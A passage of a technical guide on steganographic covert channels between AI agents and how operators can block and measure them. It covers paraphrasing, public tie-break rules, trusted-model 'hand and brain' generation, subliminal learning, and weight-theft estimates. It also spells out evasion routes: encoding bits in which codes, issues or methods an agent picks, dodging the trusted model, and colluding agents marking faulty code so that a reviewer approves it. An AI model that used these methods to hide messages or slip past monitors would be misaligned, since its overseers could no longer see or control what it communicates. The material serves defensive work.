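Harsh rewriting also damaged the summaries. A model that compared originals with rewrites judged that 16% of the harsh rewrites had lost or changed important content, compared with 3% of the mild ones. The share was 24% for the "employment" and "job" summaries. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones. Others replaced "12 years" with "a decade and a half", or an exact sum with "more than $11,000".

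The same base model did the rewriting and the judging, so the 16% is not an independent measurement. Anwar and colleagues also tested the rewriting on 2,000 ordinary summaries with no hidden signal. After harsh rewriting, a model trained to make loan decisions rejected 59% of the applications it should have rejected, down from 67%, and accepted 74% of those it should have accepted, up from 71%. The vaguer wording left out some of the high expenses and negative cash flows that justify a rejection, which made the model more inclined to approve loans. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, so an operator who checked only that figure could miss the bias.

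These experiments show that rewriting can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail against a real sender. Anwar and colleagues planted each signal by training on clear examples, and they point out that a signal a model develops by itself may be noisier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room for interpretation than a mathematical solution does, although the method a model tries first in a mathematical solution can still carry a signal.

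The receiver may not need training. In another of their experiments, a model learned to write summaries with a negative tone for applicants of one nationality and a positive tone for those of the other. An untrained model that read these summaries predicted the loan decision as well as the trained one did, with 88% accuracy, although neither could identify the applicant's nationality. Two agents that have never agreed on a code could communicate this way, because any capable reader understands a discouraging tone.

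Where the code is private, Anwar and colleagues propose giving the same message to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, then comparing their decisions. For all six signals, the receiver was right every time, while the trusted model was right 48–74% of the time. The comparison detected the favourable and unfavourable readings, which rewriting had left intact. However, the operator must already know which decision the secret would affect and be able to replay messages to the receiver safely. A receiver that deliberately performs badly during the test, or acts on the secret only much later, would escape detection.

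### Letting a public rule choose

A tie-break rule removes the signal by taking the choice away from the sender. Tailor advises operators either to enforce such a rule or to count the open choice as leakage. A gateway could apply one as follows:

1. A component that has no access to the secret lists the acceptable contents.
2. The gateway merges duplicates and sorts the list into a standard order.
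3. A public rule selects one entry.
4. The sender writes its message about that entry.
5. The gateway rejects the message if it is about anything else.

The rule can be a fixed one, such as "most severe issue first, then lowest ticket number". A fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the list is the same, and people can easily check it.

The gateway can also use public randomness if no entry should always come first. It hashes a public random value with the message number, divides the result by M and uses the remainder to pick the entry. With four issues, a remainder of 0 selects the first and a remainder of 3 the fourth. Tailor suggests taking the random value from a public beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule. As with a committed seed, the sender then can't redraw until it gets the entry it wants, provided the list is final before the value appears.

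If the reviewing agent writes the list, it can signal a weakness by listing only the weakness. The rule must then pick that entry, and the message passes every check. If the gateway requires at least one strength and one weakness, the agent can list the strength once and the weakness three times in different words. A random draw then picks the weakness 75% of the time, unless the gateway recognises the duplicates. If the agent does the reverse to signal a 0, the opening leaks about 0.19 bits per review.

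A badly placed rule can increase the leak. Suppose the agent reports the open issues itself and the gateway sorts them. Their order then carries no information, but the agent can signal by leaving issues out. Four issues have 15 non-empty subsets, so the choice of subset can carry 3.9 bits, nearly twice what the sorting removed.

For the status message, the gateway should therefore take the open issues from the issue tracker and sort them itself. This removes the 2 bits the agent could send by choosing which issue to list first. The agent must not be able to change the severity of an issue or open new ones, because either would let it decide which issue comes first.

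The choice of code is harder to constrain. Suppose a backup fails because a disk is full. Both "disk full" and "backup failed" describe the situation, so an agent that only sends true codes can hide 1 bit in its choice. It can hide 2 bits if four codes are defensible, and 3 bits if all eight are. A published order of precedence can require the agent to use the first code that applies, but this works only if someone else can check which codes apply. The gateway can measure free disk space, but it can't easily check whether a case "needs human review". An agent willing to send false codes can use all eight, whatever the facts, until somebody checks them.

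Sorting the issues reduces the message's capacity from 5 bits to 3, so leaking a 256-bit key takes 86 messages instead of 52. If the operator can also ensure that at most two codes are ever acceptable, the leak takes 256 messages.

A rule that picks the plan also discards the agent's judgement about which plan is better. Suppose an agent has two acceptable plans, one that works 95% of the time and one that works 85% of the time. A random choice between them works 90% of the time on average, so the operator loses 5 percentage points by ignoring the agent's preference. A stricter definition of "acceptable" would exclude the weaker plan, but applying it requires knowing which plan is weaker. If a trusted program could reliably determine that for every task, the operator would have little need for the untrusted agent's choice.

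The list of acceptable topics can leak the secret if it depends on it. An auditing agent might have more acceptable topics for its routine note when it has found fraud than when it has not. A public rule would then pick different topics in the two cases, even though nobody intended a signal. The component that writes the list therefore has to use only information the receiver is allowed to learn.

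### Letting a trusted model begin each step

Many decisions have no convenient list of options. A model that solves a mathematics problem can try algebra, geometry or a case-by-case search, and a programming agent can choose among algorithms that all pass the tests. In *Hand and Brain*, Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues use the term "agentic steganography" for a model hiding information in what it chooses to do. They propose a defence that doesn't need a list of options. It pairs a strong model that the operator doesn't trust, called the brain, with a small trusted model that has not seen the secret, called the hand.

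1. The brain works on the task until it reaches a decision point, such as the choice of a method.
2. The hand writes the first few tokens of the next passage.
3. The brain continues from those tokens.
4. The two models repeat this at every decision point until the task is finished.

For example, the brain may have been about to sort a list with a particular algorithm because that choice stands for a 1. The hand writes "We can use a heap", and the brain continues with a heap, which also works. The receiver then sees a choice that the hand made without access to the secret. A paraphraser would have kept the brain's original algorithm, and with it the signal. In the experiments, paraphrasing failed to remove the hidden signal wherever the researchers could measure it.

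The researchers tested the defence on four models built to hide information. One was a synthetic model for difficult mathematics problems, with a known code that allowed exact measurement. The other three were language models with about 7 billion parameters, trained to hide bits in the perspective of a summary, the algorithm in a Python program or the narrative style of a short story.

On the mathematics problems, the defence cut the capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision point, with a task accuracy of 96%. Before the defence, the choice of method carried as much information as a free choice among four or five methods. A sender would need 121 decisions to leak a 256-bit key without the defence and 3,200 with it. The result held for four hand models and five ways of grouping similar solutions into one method.

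The evidence is weaker for the three trained models, for which Krzyzanowski and colleagues report a "positive bit error rate" and a minor loss of accuracy. The receiver therefore read some bits wrongly, which may or may not be much protection. The signal disappears only when half the bits are wrong at random. If the receiver misreads 10% of them at random, each bit sent still carries 0.53 bits of information, and the sender can correct the errors by repeating the message.

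The defence also depends on the hand's output being independent of the secret. Even if the hand is never given the secret, the secret can still influence it through the text the brain has already written. If the brain spends its first paragraph praising geometry, the hand is more likely to begin the next passage geometrically. The operator could give the hand only the original task, but the hand's opening might then not fit what the brain has done so far.

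The brain could also evade the hand by following the suggested method for one sentence and then switching to a different method, or by signalling through smaller choices within the suggested one. It might be able to influence where the decision points fall. An operator should therefore compare the finished work with the hand's openings and measure the remaining covert capacity on its own tasks.

Because the hand is a small model, it may begin with a method that cannot solve the problem, and the brain then has to make it work or abandon it. If the brain is allowed to abandon poor openings, it regains some choice, because it can call any opening poor to get a different one. The protocol suits tasks with several good methods that a small model can recognise. It also requires control over the generation process, since the hand's words must be inserted into the brain's output before the brain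 continues.

### Traits that pass through training data

Strictly formatted content can influence a model even when no sender intends to hide a message. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait of another by training on its apparently unrelated output. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment as follows:

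1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. They train a "student" on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In their own runs with Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 number lists raised the share of answers that mentioned cats from 9.5% to 39%.

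The strict filter did not prevent this because it restricted the format of the lists but not the choice of numbers. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so each number can carry up to 9.8 bits, and a list of ten up to 98. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. The numbers look random to a reader, but a student trained to reproduce them picks up part of the preference.

Greedy decoding does not remove the effect either. Nief and colleagues varied the teacher's temperature and found that a preference for cats passed on most strongly when the teacher always took its most probable token, while a preference for eagles passed on better at higher temperatures. They suggest that this depends on how concentrated the teacher's probabilities are for the numbers that reveal its preference. Greedy decoding always writes a digit that the teacher strongly favours, but sampling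 shows more of the pattern when the probability is spread over several digits.

Only a few token positions seem to matter. Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait passes through divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), training on those tokens alone preserved the effect, and excluding them weakened it. The paper also measured how much each token favoured a teacher with the trait over a neutral one. On average, the five most revealing tokens in a sequence accounted for 67% of the total difference when the teacher preferred owls, and 71% when it tended to give malicious answers.

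*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the transfer is most reliable when the teacher and student derive from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which they call a steering vector. Training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, almost none of the trait passed on. Different models represent concepts in different directions, so numbers that encode a preference in one model have little effect on another.

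The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with LoRA. It also depended on the instructions in the student's prompt. A student trained and tested with a prompt that called it ChatGPT named wolves in 98% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. When the test prompt called it Qwen, the figure was below 1%. Cloud and colleagues got strong and consistent results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's training service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains the models.

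In subliminal learning, unlike deliberate messaging between agents, the teacher does not choose bits to send and the student does not decode them. The student acquires a trait by training on thousands of examples, and these experiments do not show that a model can acquire it just by reading the lists in its prompt. The trait is a general tendency, such as a preference for an animal, rather than a chosen string such as an encryption key. A cap of 3 bits per message is meant to slow the leak of a key, and it is largely unclear whether a large collection of such messages would still pass on a trait.

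The risk arises when an operator saves agents' messages and later trains another copy of the same model on them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that checking the messages for suspicious content would not help. They found a more promising sign in the gradients, the adjustments that each example would make to the student during training. When they created the teacher's bias by adding a steering vector, the gradients correlated with that vector. An auditor could use this to look for a known bias, but the result does not show that the method would find an unknown one.

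An operator can reduce the risk by training on messages from a different base model, or by leaving agents' messages out of the training data. If a task needs random numbers, the gateway can generate them so that the agent's preferences don't influence them.

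## Choosing a combination and testing it

Every defence removes some of a sender's choices and leaves others, so an operator usually needs several. In this table, "software" means the serving software, and "both" means the serving software and the model. A measure constrains both only if it runs outside the sender, normally in the gateway.

| Measure | Sender it binds | Choices it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
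|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding or committed seed, with replay | Software | Which token to send | Near-ties, and everything the model decides | A trusted copy of the model, and slower generation if replay must be exact |
| Canonicalisation | Both | Key order, spacing, equivalent spellings | Wording and content | Damage where form carries meaning |
| Paraphrasing every message | Both | Many choices of wording | Content | Changed facts, delay |
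| Fixed schema | Both | Free text | Choice among permitted values | No way to report the unforeseen |
| Fixed length and send times | Both | Size, number and timing | Missed deadlines | Delay |
| Bit budget or upload limit | Both | None, but it caps the total | Secrets smaller than the cap | Late or blocked traffic |
| Tie-break rule | Both | Choice among listed contents | Influence over the list | The agent's own judgement |
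| Trusted model begins each step | Model | Choice of method | Smaller choices within the method | Weaker methods |
| Withholding the secret | Both | None, but the sender has nothing to leak | Any other secrets it holds | The sender can't work with the secret |

Only withholding the secret reliably protects a yes-or-no fact. Alfredo Metere points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

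For larger secrets, the operator can compare the number of bits the receiver needs with the number in the secret. A routine status code needs 3 bits and an encryption key has 256, so a strict limit is practical. A program file needs thousands of bits, so a path that can carry the file can also carry a key. Model weights take trillions of bits, so even a service that sends a lot of text can make stealing them slow.

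### A public service guarding its weights

Customers of a public service pay for free text, so a fixed schema would remove the product. Paraphrasing every answer would add errors to all of them in order to stop a few thieves. The sender to fear here is a corrupted server, and replay works well against that sender. A suitable combination is:

- a gateway that draws the seeds, logs all traffic and writes the message headers itself;
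- a sampler on a separate machine, so that the model server never sees the seed;
- replay of a random sample, with the evidence pooled by user and by machine;
- no token probabilities for customers;
- an upload limit on the whole data centre, which also covers routes that replay doesn't check.

How long a theft takes depends partly on how far the thief can compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give the time in days as

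T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, and E is the number of bits each account receives per day. N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that carries hidden data.

Suppose a thief has 10,000 accounts, each receiving a million tokens a day, and wants to steal a one-terabyte model. The corrupted server hides 0.16 bits per token without replay but keeps to 0.03 with it, about the rate that went undetected on one of the models Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested.

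| Compression of the weights | Days without replay | Days with replay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 26,700 |
| 16-fold | 313 | 1,670 |
| 100-fold | 50 | 267 |

A longer theft gives the security team more chances to notice it. If the chance of discovery is p per day, a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 1% daily chance of discovery and 100-fold compression, replay cuts the thief's chance of success from 61% to 7%.

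The evidence for 16-fold compression is better than for 100-fold. A thief can compress a model more than a company would, because the company needs it to run efficiently, while the thief can repair the weights after stealing them. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens. It lost only 1.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They call this 16-fold compression, although it is nearer 14-fold if the original used 16 bits per parameter. For the much larger Llama-3-70B, they found that heavily compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals and inferred that 160-fold compression may be possible.

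Pooled evidence comes too late to protect passwords or customers' prompts. The operator should therefore still keep long-lived keys off the model servers and, for especially sensitive customers, hold each answer until it passes a replay. Rinberg and colleagues suggest regenerating any answer that fails. The gateway should reuse the seed for this, or the server could fail a replay on purpose to get a different answer.

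### Two instances exchanging routine status messages

Strict limits have few drawbacks here, because the receiver needs to know only which of a few situations applies. The operator can use a schema with eight codes and no free text. The gateway fills in the agent's name, the time, the sorted issues and the latest log lines, then writes the record in canonical form and sends it every 20 minutes.

The sender can still choose among eight codes or miss the deadline, and these nine options can carry up to 3.2 bits. It can leak at most 76 bits in an eight-hour shift. If the operator replaces a 256-bit key after each shift, the receiver still lacks at least 180 bits of it.

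Replay adds little to this combination. The schema already limits the software and the model to the same nine alternatives, and checking the tokens wouldn't reduce that number for a model that holds the secret. Cryptographic proofs would mainly add delay.

The main drawbacks are an average wait of 10 minutes and the loss of detail about unusual faults, which the "other" code and a separate alarm monitor can reduce. If the sending instance has access to a yes-or-no secret, such as whether an audit found fraud, an instance without access to it should write the status messages instead.

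### Agents planning or writing code together

Agents that write code together have to exchange programs, error messages and reasons. A corrupted server that hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token in chat answers would fit 200 to 360 bits into a 2,000-token file at the same rate. Code usually leaves less room to hide data than prose does, but a few files would still be enough to carry a key.

A strict bit limit would remove most of the benefit of using a strong model. In the compression study by Rinberg and colleagues, Claude Haiku retried 44 short Python problems that it had failed and at least one stronger model had solved. It corrected 38% of them when Claude Opus answered its ten yes-or-no questions and 36% when it answered them itself, so Opus's ten bits added almost nothing. Haiku often asked about type hints or unusual inputs when the error was somewhere else. The figure rose to 52% when Opus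 also wrote the questions, but those questions would also have to cross the restricted path.

It is safer to give all cooperating agents the same access rights and put the strict limit around the group. If every agent is allowed to know everything in the shared workspace, a hidden message between agents reveals nothing confidential to its receiver. When an agent needs a key, a separate service can sign or log in on its behalf without showing it the key.

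Strict records still work at several points in such a project. A trusted program can run the code and report "tests passed" or "tests failed" to anyone outside the group. If one agent reviews another's work, its verdict can be limited to "approve", "reject" or "ask a person". The verdict then carries at most 1.6 bits, which leaves no room for a private message to the author. But hidden coordination can do harm even when no secret is involved, for example when the author marks faulty code so that a colluding reviewer approves it. A person, or a reviewer built on a different model, is less likely to recognise the mark.

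Inside the group, a formatter and canonical tool calls remove some choices with little effort. If the operator controls generation, a small trusted model can also begin each step, which reduces the choice of algorithms. These measures do not bring the covert capacity of free text close to zero. If two agents must have different secrets and also exchange unrestricted code, the operator has to accept that either secret can leak.

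### Testing the full path

A test has to measure what a real receiver could learn after every defence has run. The operator can do this in five steps:

1. For each remaining choice, write the encoder and decoder that an adversary who knows the defence would build.
2. Send random secrets through the full path.
3. Estimate the mutual information between the sent and recovered bits.
4. Tell the sender what got through, let it adapt, and test again.
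5. Run honest traffic and measure task success.

The encoder and decoder must work with the defence switched off, because otherwise a faulty encoder could be mistaken for a successful defence. Dimgba and Williams kept an attack only if its receiver could read the complete message before any rewriting.

Metere's image tests show why a defence should be tested against an adversary that knows about it. Each colour value in an image has 8 bits, and the lowest bit barely affects what people see. When the filter rounded colours to 7 bits, a receiver that read the lowest bit could only guess. A sender that knew about the filter moved its signal up one bit, and its receiver was right every time. Rounding to 6 bits stopped both, but Metere acknowledges that the sender could move its signal up another bit.

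The secrets should be random so that the decoder can't do better by guessing a common value. The test should include steps that run only occasionally, and the decoder should get everything a real receiver would have, such as arrival times and shared files.

Choices left open by design can be used to check the encoder. In the status record, an encoder that uses the eight codes should deliver 3 bits per message, and one that delivers less is probably broken.

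In the adaptive step, the sender needs real alternatives. Dimgba and Williams let their attacker change codes after a failure, but 28 of the 48 answers allowed only one synonym code, so an attacker restricted to synonyms often had nothing to change to. Its small gains are therefore weak evidence of what a more inventive attacker could achieve. Tailor ran separate searches that favoured leakage, stealth or a balance of the two, which makes it less likely that a weakness is missed by pursuing only one goal.

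A search over many codes can also find one that works only by luck. If a test wrongly reports a leak in 5% of closed channels, testing 20 independent closed channels produces at least one false report 64% of the time. The operator should retest the best code with new secrets.

For honest traffic, the operator should run the same tasks with the defence on and off, and compare success, delay and the number of rejected messages. It should also assess the messages that the defence changed separately. In the adaptive test by Dimgba and Williams, the average similarity was 0.96 for rewritten answers but 0.987 for all 48 clean answers, because 32 of them had passed through unchanged.

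### Estimating mutual information

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 random bits, one per message, and counts what the decoder returns:

| | Recovered 0 | Recovered 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 0 | 300 | 200 |
| Sent 1 | 200 | 300 |

The decoder is right 60% of the time. The mutual information is

I = Σ p(x, y) log2 [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of trials in one cell, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares of its row and column. If the recovered bit had nothing to do with the sent bit, each cell would hold about p(x) × p(y) = 25% of the trials. The two correct cells hold 30% each and the two wrong ones 20% each, so

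I = 2 × 0.3 × log2 1.2 + 2 × 0.2 × log2 0.8 = 0.029 bits

A finite sample makes this estimate slightly too high on average, because chance alone makes the cells uneven. The Miller-Madow correction, which Metere uses, subtracts

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

for a table with r rows, c columns and N trials. In the example, it subtracts 0.0007 bits and leaves 0.028. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes about 9,000 messages. The correction matters more for larger tables. With eight codes, the table has 64 cells, and 1,000 trials require a correction of 0.035 bits.

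A common shortcut converts the decoder's accuracy a into 1 − H(a) bits, where H is the entropy of a choice with probabilities a and 1 − a. This can report a leak in a closed channel. Suppose a defence destroys the signal so thoroughly that the decoder always returns 0, and 520 of the 1,000 random secrets happen to be 0:

| | Recovered 0 | Recovered 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 0 | 520 | 0 |
| Sent 1 | 480 | 0 |

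The accuracy is 52%, which the shortcut converts to 0.001 bits. But the mutual information is exactly zero, because the decoder gives the same answer whatever the sender sent. The correction is also zero, because only one column contains results.

Accuracy can also understate a leak. If the decoder recovers all 500 zeros but only 100 of the 500 ones, it is again right 60% of the time. But whenever it returns a 1, the receiver can be certain that the sender sent a 1. The mutual information is 0.108 bits, almost four times as much as in the first table.

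Even after the correction, a closed channel gives a slightly positive estimate in about a third of tests if the decoder's answers vary at random. To judge a small positive result, the tester can shuffle the recovered bits among the messages, recalculate the estimate, and repeat this 1,000 times. If more than 50 of the shuffled estimates match or exceed the real one, chance could easily explain the result.

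An estimate of mutual information can also conflict with the decoder's score. In Tailor's most strictly controlled runs, the decoder did no better than the best fixed guess, but the estimate reached 0.064 bits. If that leak is real, leaking a key would take about 4,000 messages. The estimate might instead be an effect of the limited sample, and a shuffle test could help to settle this.

### How many trials

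Small leaks need large samples. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a decoder that is right p = 55% of the time from one that guesses. The number of trials is approximately

n = [ (0.5 × z1 + √(p(1 − p)) × z2) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The values z1 and z2 come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates the tester accepts. They are 1.645 and 0.842 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the leak. The numerator is then 1.241, and dividing it by 0.05 and squaring the result gives 617 trials.

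| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a 55% decoder | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 617 |
| 5% | 10% | 853 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,298 |

An accuracy of 55% means 0.007 bits per message, so leaking a key would take about 35,000 messages, or 25 days at one per minute. Detecting 51% accuracy takes about 15,500 trials at the first pair of error rates, because halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

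These numbers apply to independent trials. If each message carries eight bits that tend to survive or fail together, 800 bits from 100 messages may give little more evidence than 100 independent trials, so it is safer to count messages than bits.

Tests of whole-message recovery also need many messages, because a sender that can try a hundred times may need only one success. If none of 20 messages gets through, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 104 messages and no successes, the limit falls to 2.8%.

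Measuring the defence's effect on honest traffic requires similar sample sizes. Detecting a fall in task success from 90% to 85% takes about 540 tasks with the defence on and 540 with it off, at a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% chance of missing the fall. Using the same tasks in both conditions can reduce the number needed.

### Misreading the results

If a test detects no leak, that result applies only to the encoders tested. For a fixed record, the operator can count the permitted values to get a limit on the leak that holds for any encoder. Such a count isn't useful for free text, so the test report should state which encoders were used, the number of trials and the smallest leak the test could have detected.

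An average over different tasks can hide a serious leak, as Tailor's results for summaries and plans showed. The operator should therefore set a leakage limit for each kind of task and judge the system by the kind on which it does worst.

If a rewriter runs only on flagged messages, testing it alone is misleading, because a strict detector can miss nearly all synonym codes. The useful figure is the share of all hidden messages that still reach the receiver.

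Operators also overlook some of the paths a hidden message can take. Metere's checkpoint examines the text of a message but not its interactive buttons or metadata, which each need their own check. Two agents may share a log, a folder or a calendar, and one can signal to the other by naming a file or making a tool call. Before testing, the operator should list everything the sender can change and the receiver can observe.

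Edits made after the check can open further covert channels. Tailor recommends rewriting messages after approval to test whether the system detects the change, and sending human edits through the same checks as any other message.

A test result is valid only until the system changes. A new model may tend to use different words or call tools differently, and a software update can change the numerical noise, so replay must be recalibrated. Tailor also advises retesting after changes to policies, tool schemas or the checking program. The operator can keep the encoders and honest tasks as a standard suite and run it with new random secrets before each release.
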